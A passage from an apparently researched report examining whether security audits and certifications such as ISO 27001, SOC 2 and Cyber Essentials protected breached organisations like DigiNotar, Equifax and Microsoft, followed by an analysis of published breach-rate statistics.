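DigiNotar had protected its issuing servers well against burglars, with a hand scanner, a PIN code and interlocking doors, but their protection against hackers was much weaker. *DigiNotar Certificate Authority breach* (Prins, 2011), Fox-IT's interim report, found that all the issuing servers belonged to one Windows domain, a group of computers under common administration, so a single username and password gave access to all of them. The password was easy to guess by brute force. The servers that Fox-IT examined had no antivirus software,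 and the company had no secure central log of network activity. As Hoogstraaten and colleagues explain, most logs were stored on servers that the intruder controlled, and the intruder had tampered with the logs.

As a further safeguard, the secret keys for signing certificates were kept in a separate hardware device, and an employee had to insert a smartcard to activate them. But some servers had been signing routine lists automatically, which they could do only while a key was active. An intruder who controlled such a server could use the key without having the smartcard.

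DigiNotar's auditors had apparently not raised the single domain or the missing central log. The company's bankruptcy trustee said so when objecting to the decision by OPTA, the Dutch telecommunications regulator, to end DigiNotar's registration. The trustee had an interest in defending the company, but OPTA did not dispute the claim. It replied in *Beslissing op bezwaar beeindiging registratie Diginotar* (2012) that an auditor's silence about a security measure does not prove that the measure meets a recognised standard. Dutch law presumed that a company with a certificate like PwC's met the legal requirements, but OPTA held that Fox-IT's findings had overturned the presumption. DigiNotar had broken the rules on access rights and separation of roles in ETSI TS 101 456, one of the two standards PwC had certified it against.

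The audit reports might show whether the auditors missed the shared domain, judged it acceptable or never checked. Dirkx notes that audits in this field ranged from checks of management routines to close study of the technology, and that the government had paid little attention to the difference. The responsible ministry had assumed that DigiNotar kept its systems separate and had trusted the auditor. OPTA usually asked for the annual audit report around August, so it had not yet requested the March report when the crisis began.

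The attack's suspected link to Iran's government is unproved. The intruder usually hid behind other people's computers, but once connected directly from an address in Iran by mistake, correcting the error within seconds. Several other addresses the intruder used were also in Iran. A script on one server contained a phrase that Prins translates as "I will sacrifice my soul for my leader", which investigators had also found after an attack on another certificate issuer, Comodo, in March 2011. SecurityWeek quotes a hacker who claimed responsibility and said the attack was revenge on the Dutch for the 1995 massacre at Srebrenica. Mass interception of Iranians' email would have suited their government, but Fox-IT thought the attacker had most likely redirected users by feeding false addresses to internet directory servers, which an outsider can do without controlling the networks.

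### Starwood and Marriott

When Marriott bought Starwood in 2016, an intruder had already been in Starwood's network for two years. The UK Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the data protection regulator, describes the attack in *ICO fines Marriott International Inc £18.4million*, published on WiredGov. In 2014 an unknown attacker installed a web shell, code that gives remote control of a device, on a Starwood machine. The attacker then added malware that gave administrator privileges, collected other users' passwords, and copied the database of hotel reservations. The attack went undetected until September 2018 (Stephenson Harwood, 2020) and affected an estimated 339 million guest records. The fine covers only the period from 25 May 2018, when the EU's General Data Protection Regulation took effect.

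Marriott had hired an outside firm to audit it against PCI DSS, the payment-card standard, and the firm reported that multi-factor authentication was in place for the systems concerned. According to Bird & Bird's *Information Commissioner fines Marriott International Inc. £18.4 million*, this was incorrect, but the ICO considered it reasonable for Marriott to have relied on the firm's reports. Simmons & Simmons' *Marriott penalty notice* records that Marriott did have multi-factor authentication, so the control probably protected some accounts or routes and not others. An auditor who checked the settings on one route could have reported in good faith that the control existed and been wrong about the rest.

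Misreporting a weakness is a more serious error than failing to mention it, because it gives the company a reason to stop looking. The planted-flaw tests of PCI certifiers did not cover audits of this kind, so the case adds some evidence that closer inspection can also produce false results.

The ICO identified four principal failings by Marriott. The first was that Marriott did not adequately monitor what users did after logging in, particularly those with administrator privileges. The other three concerned database monitoring, the protection of critical systems, and encryption. The ICO did not count the missing second login step among the four.

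The card standard, PCI DSS, was also meant to protect card data rather than all guest information. Clifford Chance's *Information Commissioner imposes second significantly reduced GDPR penalty* (2020) reports that Marriott pointed to its use of PCI DSS, but the ICO replied that following guidance on one type of personal data did not reduce Marriott's responsibility for all the others. Unlike a thief who wants money, an intelligence service would probably care less about card numbers than about who stayed where, when, and on which passport. An accurate PCI audit could have left much of that information unexamined.

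The public attribution of the Marriott breach to China relies on statements by American officials. In February 2020 the US attorney general, William Barr, listed the breach among Chinese thefts of Americans' personal data while announcing charges over the Equifax breach. He brought no charges over Marriott. In its account of the attack, the ICO describes the attacker as unknown.

### Equifax

In those charges, the US Department of Justice accused four members of China's People's Liberation Army of breaking into Equifax and stealing its data. China denied involvement. An indictment is an accusation not yet proved at trial, but it names individuals and describes specific acts, so the attribution is much firmer than in the other two cases.

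Equifax also had the best-documented certificate of the three companies. The Office of the Privacy Commissioner of Canada's *Investigation into Equifax Inc. and Equifax Canada Co.’s compliance with PIPEDA* (2019) confirms that the American parent company held a global ISO 27001 certificate that was in force at the time of the breach and also covered Equifax Canada. According to the certification, issued by Ernst & Young's subsidiary EY CertifyPoint, Equifax had complied with the standard since at least 2011. The auditors came every year but examined only a sample of sites in more than 13 countries. They had not sampled the Toronto headquarters, where most of Equifax Canada's security staff worked, since at least 2014. The attackers did not enter through Toronto, so this gap did not cause the breach, but it shows that a certificate can cover an office that no auditor has visited for years.

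The Equifax break-in started with a known flaw in Apache Struts, the software behind a website where Americans could dispute errors in their credit records. The company learned of the flaw and its fix on 8 March 2017 and sent an internal alert, but the responsible employees did not install the fix. A scanner that should have caught this searched the wrong directory. The attackers entered on 13 May, 66 days after Equifax learned of the flaw.

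Firewalls separated Equifax's website from its other databases, but their settings let a wide range of requests through. The Office of the Privacy Commissioner of Canada called them "glass walls" because the attackers could not pass them but could still see and copy the data behind them. The attackers also reached a shared storage area with about 11,000 old files, some containing unencrypted usernames and passwords. The attackers went unnoticed for 77 days because Equifax had let a digital certificate on an internal system expire. When staff renewed it on 29 July, they could see the suspicious traffic, and the company contained the attack the next day.

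Other testers had given Equifax much worse marks than its certificate suggested:

- In December 2015, outside penetration testers reported that Equifax's external network did not meet its security objectives.
- In January 2016, an audit firm judged the outer defences at several sites, including Equifax Canada, to be below average for the financial technology industry.
- In December 2016, penetration testers found the external network still inadequate and repeated some of their earlier findings.
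- In July 2017, with the attackers already inside, a follow-up report stated that Equifax had only partly repaired some of the high-risk flaws.

The Canadian investigators concluded that these reports plainly described practices that did not comply with ISO 27001. It is unclear whether EY CertifyPoint had seen the reports. Equifax Canada had seen them, but it checked the parent company's security only by collecting the ISO certificates. According to the UK's Financial Conduct Authority (FCA 2023), the British subsidiary also knew of serious patching problems at the parent and took no action.

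Equifax also renewed its PCI DSS certification every year. The standard requires an assessment to cover every system that handles card data, but the parent company had left out a database containing the card details of Canadians who had paid by telephone. The attackers obtained information from that database. Equifax Canada had a separate PCI certification and had put off renewing it since September 2016, saying it needed to concentrate on improving its overall security.

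The Office of the Privacy Commissioner of Canada took the view that a company may generally rely on a current certificate if the certifier and the standard are both appropriate and nothing else the company knows points to security problems. It considered ISO 27001 an appropriate standard and EY CertifyPoint a suitably expert firm, but Equifax Canada knew of other signs of security problems. The regulator recommended that, every two years for six years, Equifax Canada provide a detailed audit report and a certification covering all the Canadian data for which it was responsible.

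### How each control had failed

The three companies' weaknesses fall into different categories, and auditors had dealt with them differently:

| Control | Condition at the time of the attack | What the auditors had reported |
|---|---|---|
| DigiNotar: separate administration of the issuing servers | Absent | No objection, according to the trustee |
| DigiNotar: secure central log | Absent | No objection, according to the trustee |
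| Starwood: multi-factor authentication | Partial | In place |
| Equifax: installing fixes for known flaws | A process existed, but staff did not carry it out | ISO 27001 certificate in force; penetration testers had reported serious problems |
| Equifax: card-data protections for one database | Outside the scope of the PCI assessment | Not examined |
| Equifax: digital certificate needed to detect suspicious traffic | Allowed to expire | No known finding |

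Starwood is the only one of these cases with clear evidence that auditors described a control wrongly. DigiNotar's auditors seem to have accepted an arrangement that the standard did not allow. Equifax's certifier may have examined a sound written process at the sites it visited and never seen the neglected servers.

The Equifax case also shows that a company may not fix the faults it finds. Equifax had tripled its spending on IT security between 2014 and 2017 and nearly doubled its security staff. It had paid for penetration tests that found serious weaknesses, but 19 months after the first report it still had not finished fixing them. A customer could not have learned any of this from the ISO certificate, but could have seen from the two test reports that the same findings came up twice.

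### Whether a correct audit would have stopped the attackers

A correct audit of DigiNotar might well have stopped this intruder. Updating the web servers would have closed the way in, and separate domains with strong passwords would have made the issuing servers much harder to reach. Prins found some of the intruder's tools amateurish and others very advanced. No known step in the attack required a state's resources, so SL2 defences might have been enough.

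Better security at DigiNotar might not have protected Iranian email users. Browsers at the time generally accepted a certificate for any website from any issuer they trusted, so an attacker needed to break into only one issuer. The signature from the Comodo attack suggests that the same intruder had already obtained false certificates elsewhere. If DigiNotar had turned the attacker away in June, the attacker could have moved on to another issuer with weaker defences.

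Starwood's auditors had less chance of preventing the theft. Multi-factor authentication works well against someone who has only a stolen password, but this intruder had malware and administrator privileges inside the network and could have taken over a connection after an employee logged in correctly. If an accurate report had led Marriott to require multi-factor authentication on every account, the intruder would probably have lost some routes through the network and needed time to find others. A search for the cause of the false report might also have uncovered the malware. But the ICO's findings suggest that close monitoring of administrators and databases would have done more to end the intrusion.

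Equifax could have blocked the attackers' route by installing one fix. Its policy gave staff 48 hours to fix critical flaws, so an ISO auditor who found that they routinely missed the deadline could have recorded a nonconformity and put the certificate at risk. Even patching within the 21 days that RAND's SL2 allows for production systems would have closed the flaw by 29 March, more than six weeks before the break-in. But an annual audit could not be expected to catch one missed fix within two months, so it would have had to improve the whole patching process beforehand.

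That would probably only have delayed a state attacker. A military hacking unit that wanted the records of most American adults could have tried another unpatched server, a stolen password or a zero-day. The permissive firewalls would then have exposed the same databases. Auditors might not have objected to those settings, because Equifax had a business reason for them. It said the dispute website needed data from elsewhere in the company to detect fraud. The Canadian investigators accepted this reason for a few of the databases and named a safer design, an intermediary program that would return only the specific facts the website needed. Equifax could have chosen either design under ISO 27001.

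## State breaches by routes the audits did not test

A stricter audit might have found the weak password at DigiNotar or the late patching at Equifax, but state attackers can also use routes that a routine audit hardly touches. In 2023 a hacking group linked to China used a stolen cryptographic key to forge Microsoft login credentials and read the email of senior American officials. Microsoft had ISO/IEC 27001 certification for the email service, and a SOC 2 examination of neighbouring systems covered the period of the attack, so outsiders can compare what the attackers did with what the auditors examined.

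### What Microsoft's certificates covered

The breached service was Exchange Online, which hosts email for companies and governments. Microsoft's *ISO/IEC 27001:2013 Information Security Management Standards* (2023), a compliance page dated 19 May 2023, when the attack was under way, lists the service as covered. The list includes the commercial version and three versions for US government bodies and their contractors. Microsoft said auditors examined these services at least once a year. Schellman (2023) reported carrying out an ISO/IEC 27001 recertification review of Azure, Microsoft's cloud computing platform, and other online services.

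The SOC 2 evidence comes from Microsoft's *System and Organization Controls (SOC) 2 Report* on Azure for 1 October 2022 to 30 September 2023, a period that includes the whole known attack. The auditor, Deloitte, noted four exceptions and gave a clean opinion. This examination was much larger than METR's or Discourse's. It covered availability, processing integrity and confidentiality as well as security, and Deloitte also judged the controls against criteria for cloud providers from the Cloud Security Alliance and Germany's federal office for information security. Exchange Online is part of Office 365, for which Microsoft provides separate SOC reports, but the Azure report shows how auditors tested the same kinds of control in a closely related system.

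### How the attackers got in

The fullest account of the attack is the *Review of the Summer 2023 Microsoft Exchange Online Intrusion* (2024) by the Cyber Safety Review Board, a panel of US officials and private experts that investigated major breaches. The board consulted 20 organisations for the review, including Microsoft, which cooperated fully.

When someone logs in to a cloud service, the identity system issues a token, a short piece of data that other services accept as proof of who the user is. The system signs each token with a secret key. Anyone who has the key can make valid tokens for other people's accounts without knowing a password or passing a second login step. The main events were as follows:

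- 2016: Microsoft created a signing key for its consumer accounts.
- 2021: Microsoft stopped replacing its consumer keys after a major outage linked to the manual procedure. It had meant to retire the 2016 key that March but left it valid, and it had no system to warn staff about old keys.
- April–August 2021: The same hacking group was inside Microsoft's corporate network, where it looked for documents about identity systems.
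- May 2023: The group began to read email with tokens that it had signed with the 2016 key.
- 16 June 2023: The US State Department reported suspicious activity to Microsoft.
- 24 June 2023: Microsoft invalidated the key.

A consumer key should not have opened organisations' accounts. But Microsoft had listed its consumer and business keys in one place at customers' request, and had not adequately updated the software that checks tokens to tell the two kinds of key apart. The group could use the key and this flaw to open almost any Exchange Online account in the world. It entered accounts at 22 organisations and 503 related personal accounts, and downloaded about 60,000 emails from the State Department alone.

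When the review ended, Microsoft had drawn up 46 hypotheses but still did not know how or when the group had obtained the key. In September 2023 it told the public that the key had most probably leaked through a crash dump, a file that records a program's memory when the program fails. Microsoft soon realised that it had never found such a file with the key in it, but did not correct the statement until March 2024. It suspects a connection with the 2021 intrusion but has produced no specific evidence.

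### The attack beside the audited controls

Microsoft believes that the 2021 intrusion began at Affirmed Networks, a company it bought in 2020, where the group had compromised an engineer's device. Microsoft gave the engineer a corporate login, and the group captured a token and used it to pose as the engineer. The next table compares these and the later steps with the nearest controls that Microsoft describes in its Azure report.

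| Step in the attack | Nearest control in the Azure report | Why a company could pass and still be open to the attack |
|---|---|---|
| A compromised device joined the corporate network | Staff receive access only when their work requires it | The engineer was a genuine employee who needed access |
| The group reused the engineer's token | Two-step login to production systems | A token shows that the login has already taken place |
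| The 2016 key stayed valid | Regular replacement of the keys that Azure services use among themselves | The stolen key belonged to the consumer login system, which the examination left out |
| Exchange Online accepted a consumer key | Security tests of new software against defined criteria | Software can pass every planned test if nobody plans to try the wrong kind of key |
| Microsoft did not notice the forged tokens | Logging, with alerts about possible unauthorised activity | The tokens carried a genuine signature, and Microsoft did not check them against a record of tokens it had issued |

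The third row comes closest to a direct test of the weakness. Deloitte sampled nine secrets, such as keys and certificates, from the first half of the year and found one that staff had not replaced on schedule. It found no failures among 16 secrets from the second half. Deloitte examined the right kind of control and reported a real fault in it, but looked at different keys. Microsoft's description of Azure's web portal says the report does not cover consumer accounts or their login mechanisms. A careful customer could have learned from this that Deloitte had not examined the consumer login system, but not that Microsoft had stopped replacing that system's keys.

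Microsoft's management also reported "no significant system incidents" during the year that resulted from inadequate controls or seriously breached its commitments. Deloitte signed its opinion on 17 November 2023, four months after Microsoft had publicly disclosed the email breach. Management's statement may be correct for the Azure system as management had defined it, but a customer would have been wrong to apply it to Microsoft's cloud services in general.

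The ISO certifier had more reason to look at the consumer keys, because Exchange Online was in scope and shared a list of keys with the consumer system. The standard's reference controls also include key management. An auditor who asked for the age of every key that Exchange Online trusted could have noticed one from 2016. But the auditor would first have had to suspect that a consumer key mattered to a business service, a connection Microsoft's own engineers had overlooked.

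Someone could have found the faulty token check only by signing a token with a consumer key and presenting it to a business account. The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) tried to recreate the attack afterwards but could not forge a token because it did not have the key. Microsoft's own testers could presumably have used a key made for the purpose. An elite testing team like those RAND asks for at SL3 would have had a much better chance of finding the flaw than an auditor who inspects records of earlier tests.

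### Security culture and the government's rules

The Cyber Safety Review Board concluded that the intrusion was preventable and that Microsoft's security culture was inadequate. It accepted that any one of the failings might be understandable, but objected to the pattern. Microsoft had automated key replacement for its business login system but not for its consumer one. It had then stopped replacing the consumer keys manually, without a substitute, and had learned of the theft only because a customer called. In January 2024, Microsoft disclosed another breach, by a group that the US government has attributed to Russia's foreign intelligence service. The group read sensitive corporate email and gained access to source code and internal systems.

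SOC 2 covers some aspects of culture, and Microsoft describes a code of conduct, compulsory security training and regular performance reviews. Deloitte could check that these existed and that staff took part. Such records reveal little about how managers choose when a security measure threatens to interrupt a service, and that choice left the 2016 key in use. The investigators knew which decision to ask about because the breach had already happened, whereas an auditor has to examine many controls without knowing which of them an attacker will test.

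The investigators also found that the government's own security rules, which are more detailed than the SOC 2 criteria, "do not consistently require sound practices around key management or token issuance". This matters beyond Microsoft because FedRAMP draws many of its controls from NIST SP 800-53, the catalogue behind the draft SL5 standard. RAND's SL4 benchmark also includes measures equivalent to FedRAMP High, which alone might not have closed the gap, although RAND adds many others.

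The panel made several proposals to strengthen the rules:

- FedRAMP would re-examine old authorisations periodically, with attention to very widely used services and especially valuable systems.
- Government security experts would carry out special reviews of authorised services in high-impact situations.
- NIST would add the missing protections for identity systems to its catalogue.
- CISA would check every year which of the recommended protections each major cloud provider to the government had in place, and publish the results, including any refusal to answer.

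Unlike a certificate, the last of these would let buyers see whether a provider had a particular defence against forged tokens, and compare providers.

### Measures that exposed the attack or could have blocked it

The State Department discovered the attack through an alert its own staff had written, known internally as "Big Yellow Taxi", which analysed a log of access to individual mailboxes. The alert had produced false alarms before, and the activity it flagged on 16 June could have been innocent, but the security team investigated and contacted Microsoft the same day.

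The log was available only to customers who paid for a premium licence. The State Department had one, but the alert came too late to prevent the theft because the group had already been active for about a month. With the cheaper licence, the department might have left the group reading email for much longer. British victims did not have the log, which made it harder for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre to verify what Microsoft said about earlier activity. The investigators wanted FedRAMP to strengthen its minimum rules for logging and make providers supply such logs without extra charge, which suggests that compliance with the existing rules had not been enough to give every agency the log.

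Other cloud providers had designed their identity systems in ways that would have made the stolen key less useful:

- Google relied as far as possible on tokens that it records in a database when it issues them. It can then reject a token that has a valid signature but no matching record. It also replaced keys automatically where it could.
- Amazon Web Services gave each customer's users separate keys and had every request signed for one specific action, so an intruder could not capture a general-purpose token and use it elsewhere.
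- Oracle required a separate pair of keys for each customer, which limits the damage from the theft of any one of them.

According to the Cyber Safety Review Board, the other providers adopted their defences in response to Operation Aurora, a 2009 campaign against Google and dozens of other companies. Google's researchers have linked the group behind the Microsoft attack to that campaign. Experience with a state attacker, rather than a compliance rule, seems to have prompted the redesign. Amazon's cloud service also has a SOC 2 report, so a buyer who checked only for that report would have seen no difference between Amazon and Microsoft.

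The comparison is limited because the investigators learned about these designs from the companies themselves and did not report any attempt to break them. Replacing keys every month also might not have prevented the attack. It would have made a key stolen in 2021 useless long before 2023, but if the group stole the key in the spring of 2023, monthly replacement would only have shortened the attack.

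The designs would have blocked or narrowed one route into the mailboxes, but the group might still have tried others. Almost as soon as Microsoft invalidated the key, it saw the attackers try to get back into the same mailboxes by phishing, or tricking users into revealing their logins.

### Attacks on F5, BeyondTrust and Binance

This section includes three later attacks only to show how varied the routes are and why states choose large suppliers. Counting them as failures of certification would require knowing which certificate covered each breached system at the time.

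F5 makes equipment and software that manage and protect network traffic. The Hacker News (2025) reported that F5 learned of an intruder in its systems on 9 August 2025 and told investors in October that a "highly sophisticated nation-state threat actor" had kept long-term access. The intruder had taken part of the source code of BIG-IP, F5's main product line, and information about flaws that F5 had not yet made public. These files could help the attacker break into the systems of F5's customers. Bloomberg Government's *US Warns of ‘Catastrophic’ Hacks After Cyber Firm F5 Breach* (2025) describes alerts from American and British agencies. The law firm Lowenstein Sandler notes that independent reviews found no sign that the intruder had altered F5's code.

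Of the controls that auditors check, security monitoring is the most relevant to long-term access by an intruder. An auditor can confirm that a company collects logs and that staff dealt with a sample of alerts. An intruder who sets off no alerts won't appear in that sample, so the monitoring can appear to work well while the intruder is inside.

The 2024 attack on BeyondTrust resembled the one on Microsoft. BeyondTrust supplies software that lets technicians operate other people's computers remotely. A suspected state attacker obtained a key that protected the online version, according to a US Treasury letter quoted in The Stack's *US Treasury breached after BeyondTrust API key leaked*. The attacker used it to reach Treasury workstations and some unclassified documents (SiliconANGLE 2024). The incident involved 17 customers, according to *BeyondTrust Discloses Data Breach Details* (2025),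 a notice from Western Australia's government security centre (WA SOC).

An auditor would normally check how a company stores its keys and who may use them. The company can pass that check even if one copy of a key has leaked by an unrecorded route. GBHackers' *BeyondTrust Zero-Day Breach* (2025) reports that the attack did not affect the separate systems BeyondTrust runs under FedRAMP. Stricter requirements may have helped, but the stolen key may also not have worked there.

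*How Did Binance Get Hacked?* (Kanchwala, 2026) reports that attackers approached an engineer at Binance, a cryptocurrency exchange, with a sham job interview and used a malicious coding assignment to take control of the engineer's work laptop. They then used the company's internal AI tools to reach the systems that approve transfers. *Binance says a fake job interview led to its $6.3B hack* (Constantin, 2026) adds that they had tampered with a developer tool. The theft on 29 October 2026 followed months of preparation. The FBI blamed TraderTraitor, a North Korean hacking group, according to *FBI confirms it thinks North Korean hackers hit Binance* (Fadilpašić, 2026).

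Auditors commonly test whether employees have completed security training and whether their laptops have malware protection. An engineer can meet both requirements and still run malicious code in a convincing assignment from a supposed recruiter. An auditor could also find that the company had properly approved an internal AI tool's access to sensitive systems, but that approval would not stop an intruder who had taken control of the tool or of an authorized user's account.

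### What case reports can establish

Microsoft's ISO certification covered Exchange Online, yet a group working in China's interest read Exchange Online mailboxes for weeks. This case shows that certification is not sufficient protection against a state. Certification may still make a breach less likely, which no single breach can disprove.

Case reports also cannot show that certified companies fare worse than others, because nearly every large supplier is certified. Suppose, purely for illustration, that 95% of large suppliers hold a certificate and that certified and uncertified suppliers are otherwise alike. If certificates halve the risk of a breach, the certified share of breached suppliers would be (0.95 × 0.5) / (0.95 × 0.5 + 0.05 × 1), or about 90%. The same calculation for other effects gives this:

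| Effect of a certificate on the risk of a breach | Certified share of breached suppliers | Expected number of uncertified suppliers in ten breaches |
|---|---|---|
| Halves it | 90% | 1.0 |
| None | 95% | 0.5 |
| Doubles it | 97% | 0.3 |

Someone who collected ten breaches would probably find nine or ten certified victims whether certificates help a great deal, do nothing or do harm. A long list of certified companies that states have broken into therefore does not show which of the three is true.

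The list also leaves out successful defences. A company that stops an intruder at the first step has little reason to announce it and may never learn who the intruder was. Undetected breaches are missing too, which can make careful organisations look worse than careless ones. The State Department knew about the theft of its email because it had paid for better logs and had written its own alert. An organisation without those logs or that alert might have lost as much and reported nothing. Disclosure can also come late, as when F5 waited 67 days after discovering its intruder to make the breach public, at the request of the US Department of Justice.

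States also choose their targets for what an attack could gain them. Microsoft held the mailboxes of officials who managed relations with China, F5's code could help an attacker enter many other networks, and Binance held billions of dollars that thieves could move electronically. Large suppliers like these attract skilled attackers, and their many customers press them to get certified. Certified companies could therefore suffer more state attacks than uncertified ones even if every certificate reduced its holder's risk.

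Investigators who search a breached company thoroughly usually find neglected controls, but a company that no state has attacked might have just as many. The Microsoft review partly avoided this problem by asking how other large providers protected their keys. To measure the effect of certification itself, researchers would need breach rates for certified and uncertified companies of similar size and value.

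## Breach rates of certified and uncertified organisations

A few certification schemes have published figures for their certified organisations as a group. The best known comes from the United Kingdom, where the government says organisations with a basic security certificate make 92% fewer insurance claims than those without one. The figure is hard to interpret because organisations that seek certificates differ from the rest in several ways.

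### Insurance claims under Cyber Essentials

The UK's Cyber Essentials scheme, launched in 2014, requires five kinds of basic control: firewalls, secure settings, prompt software updates, limits on user accounts and protection against malware. For the standard certificate, an organisation assesses itself and an outside body verifies the answers. The higher level, Cyber Essentials Plus, adds independent tests of a sample of the organisation's systems. According to the *Cyber Essentials impact evaluation* (2024), a study for the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, the scheme aims to stop the most common internet attacks, which use readily available tools and techniques.

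*A decade of Cyber Essentials*, an article by Anne W, head of industry assurance at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), attributes the 92% figure to the company that provides the free insurance that comes with the certificate. The article does not give the number of policies or claims, or explain how the insurer chose the uncertified group. DSIT's *Summary of research on the economic impact of cyber attacks* (2025) repeats the figure, also without explaining the method. An earlier version of the figure is a little clearer. Using claims from 2022, the NCSC reported that certified organisations made 80% fewer claims than uncertified ones with the same insurance policy.

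The policy itself may exaggerate the difference. It is free for certified organisations with a turnover below £20 million and covers losses of up to £25,000. Some organisations that took it told DSIT's researchers that they already had better cover, so they might not claim on the free policy even after a serious attack. An uncertified organisation that pays for the same policy probably expects to use it.

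Careful organisations may also be more likely to get certified, and this alone can produce a large gap in claim rates. Suppose that careful organisations have a 1% chance of making a claim each year, careless ones have a 10% chance, and the certificate changes nothing. If 90% of certified organisations are careful but only 20% of uncertified ones are, 1.9% of the certified group and 8.2% of the uncertified group would claim, a difference of 77%. The Record's *Trickle-down cyber economics* reported that only about 31,000 organisations held a certificate in February 2024, fewer than 1% of those eligible. Many certified organisations told DSIT's researchers that they would have adopted the controls anyway.

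Careful and careless organisations would have to differ much more sharply to produce the whole 92% in this way. Many organisations also had little choice about certification. In a survey of 606 current and former certificate holders, 35% gave a contract requirement as their main reason for first getting certified, 17% a customer's requirement, and 16% a wish to improve their security. In an earlier evaluation cited by DSIT, the five controls dealt with 99% of the vulnerabilities that attackers could exploit from the internet, and none were dealt with when the controls were absent. The certificate therefore probably prevents some claims, but the insurer's figure does not show how many.

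The evidence on suppliers is weaker. In October 2024 a UK government minister said organisations that require Cyber Essentials from their suppliers have fewer incidents through those suppliers. In the evaluation published the same day, only 8% of certificate holders had noticed such a reduction, 35% had not, and 57% found it too hard to judge.

The benefits of Cyber Essentials may not extend to ISO/IEC 27001. The researchers also surveyed 53 organisations that had an ISO 27001 certificate but not Cyber Essentials, and 42% said they met only some of the five technical controls that Cyber Essentials requires. The sample is small and the answers are self-reported. Still, if those controls are what prevents the claims, a management-system certificate that allows a company to omit some of them may prevent fewer.

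### HITRUST's published breach rates

HITRUST is an American organisation that writes security requirements, reviews the work of outside assessors and issues its own certificates. Its requirements are more specific than the SOC 2 criteria, and it updates them using data on real attacks. HITRUST's *Trust Report 2026* (2026) states that 99.62% of certified environments, the particular systems a certificate covers, reported no breach in 2025. The report contrasts this with surveys in which 40% or more of companies had suffered a breach.

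One of those surveys is DSIT's *Cyber security breaches survey 2025* (2025), in which 43% of UK businesses had identified a breach or attack in the past year. That figure includes phishing attacks, even if nobody was deceived. DSIT's research on economic impact used a much narrower measure, successful ransomware attacks, in which criminals typically lock a victim's data and demand payment. The three rates count quite different events:

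| Source | Share affected in a year | What counts |
|---|---|---|
| HITRUST, certified environments | 0.38% | A reported breach inside the certified system |
| DSIT survey, UK businesses | 43% | Any breach or attack that the business identified, anywhere in the organisation |
| DSIT estimate, large UK companies | 2.45% | A successful ransomware attack |

The survey's rate is about 113 times HITRUST's, but the ransomware rate is only about six times HITRUST's. Even the ransomware comparison is unfair, because that estimate covers whole companies, while a certified system is usually only part of a company's network. A better test would compare certified systems with similar uncertified systems in the same companies.

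HITRUST also says that 0.56% of certified environments reported a breach over four years. This matches the average of its four yearly rates (0.64%, 0.64%, 0.59% and 0.38%). If the same environments had stayed certified throughout and each year's risk were independent, each one's chance of at least one breach in four years would be about 2.2%, which is still low.

HITRUST learns of breaches in three ways. Certified organisations must report them under their contracts, assessors ask about them a year after the most demanding type of assessment, and HITRUST's staff search public sources. All three can miss an intrusion that the certified organisation has not noticed or prefers to hide. HITRUST also has an interest in a favourable comparison, because it earns money from certification and presents the low rates as proof that its product works. No independent body appears to have checked the count.

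HITRUST's check of published health breaches depends less on its customers' honesty. US healthcare organisations must report to the government any breach that affects at least 500 people, and the government publishes these reports. HITRUST found that none of the 50 largest breaches published in 2025 had occurred in a certified environment. The strength of this evidence depends on how common certified environments are. Even if certification had no effect, there would be a 61% chance of finding none among 50 breaches if certified environments made up 1% of the systems at risk, and an 8% chance if they made up 5%.

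### Studies of audits and later breaches

Some of the best research concerns financial audits. Auditors of American public companies also test computer controls that could affect the accounts, such as who can change financial records. In *Financial Statement Audits and Data Breaches*, Liu (2025) studied whether this testing also helps prevent breaches. Audit firms have a reason to improve their testing of these controls when the US audit regulator inspects them and finds fault with it. They can also apply lessons from a breach at one client to others. Liu found that clients whose auditors improved their testing became significantly less likely to suffer a breach.

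This design largely avoids the problem that careful companies are more likely to choose certification, because a client does not decide when the regulator criticises its auditor. Every company in the study was audited, and the comparison was between auditors who tested well and those who tested less well, so the result supports thorough auditing more than having a certificate. It may not carry over fully to SOC 2 or ISO/IEC 27001, which have different supervisors and rules, but it is good evidence that an auditor's work can make a company safer.

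*The Information Content of Sarbanes-Oxley in Predicting Security Breaches* (Westland, 2018) examined whether audit results predict breaches. The Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 requires American listed companies to state whether their controls over financial reporting work. Management gives its own view, and an outside auditor reviews the controls. Westland combined these reports for 3,398 companies between 2005 and 2015 with public records of 213 breaches at 184 of them.

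The reports had almost no predictive value for hacking and malware. The statistical model explained only 4% to 5% of the variation, and no measure of the auditor's or management's opinion had an effect distinguishable from chance.

The paper's summary states that auditors had judged controls ineffective in 100% of credit-card breaches and about 33% of insider breaches, but effective in 88% of breaches involving portable devices. These percentages appear to be regression coefficients (−0.995, −0.32 and 0.88) that Westland read as shares of breaches. Such a coefficient estimates how breaches change with the auditor's opinion when the other factors stay the same. Only the credit-card coefficient differed reliably from zero, and management's opinion had an almost equal effect in the opposite direction, so the two effects nearly cancelled out when the auditor and management agreed.

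Westland also projected that an unfavourable audit opinion would make breaches about 8.5% more frequent. He based this on an estimated difference of 175 days in an average interval of 2,048 days between breaches. The standard error was 120 days, so the estimate is compatible with no effect. In the regression, companies with a favourable opinion had the shorter interval, but the paper's table of conclusions reverses the sign. The study is therefore not good evidence that these audit opinions predict hacking.

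No comparably careful study of breach rates appears to exist for ISO/IEC 27001 or SOC 2. *The effect of information security certification announcements on the market value* examined 111 ISO/IEC 27001 announcements and found that share prices tended to rise, but this measures investors' expectations rather than attackers' success. A thesis by Pandey compares certified and uncertified organisations among 40 major breaches. Because its sample includes only breached organisations, it cannot give the breach rate of either group.

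### Which organisations seek certificates

Certificates can attract organisations that deserve little trust. The economist Benjamin Edelman compared websites with and without a privacy seal and found that the sites with a seal were less trustworthy. He attributed this to adverse selection. A dubious website gains more from a seal than a website that customers already trust, so many dubious sites will apply if the standard is low enough for them to pass.

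Companies also seek audits because they hold data that others care about. *Cyber risk and voluntary Service Organization Control (SOC) audits* (Schoenfeld, 2024), one of the first systematic studies of the family of audits that includes SOC 2, found that about 29% of the companies in the S&P 500, an index of large American companies, had such an audit. Companies that managed data for other businesses were more likely to have one. Such companies are attractive targets, like the large suppliers that states have attacked.

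The audits varied widely in scale. Schoenfeld found that they were associated with about $900,000 a year in extra audit-related fees, or roughly 3,000 hours of work at $300 an hour. Alphabet, Google's parent company, paid $6.2 million for them in 2018. An average over all holders of a SOC 2 report would combine audits this large with ones that cost a few thousand dollars.

A simple comparison of breach rates can mislead in either direction. A certificate looks more effective than it is if careful organisations are more likely to seek one, and less effective if dubious organisations or attractive targets are. To separate these influences, a researcher needs to know how secure each organisation was before certification, or to study organisations that were certified for reasons unrelated to security.

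### South Korea's national certificate

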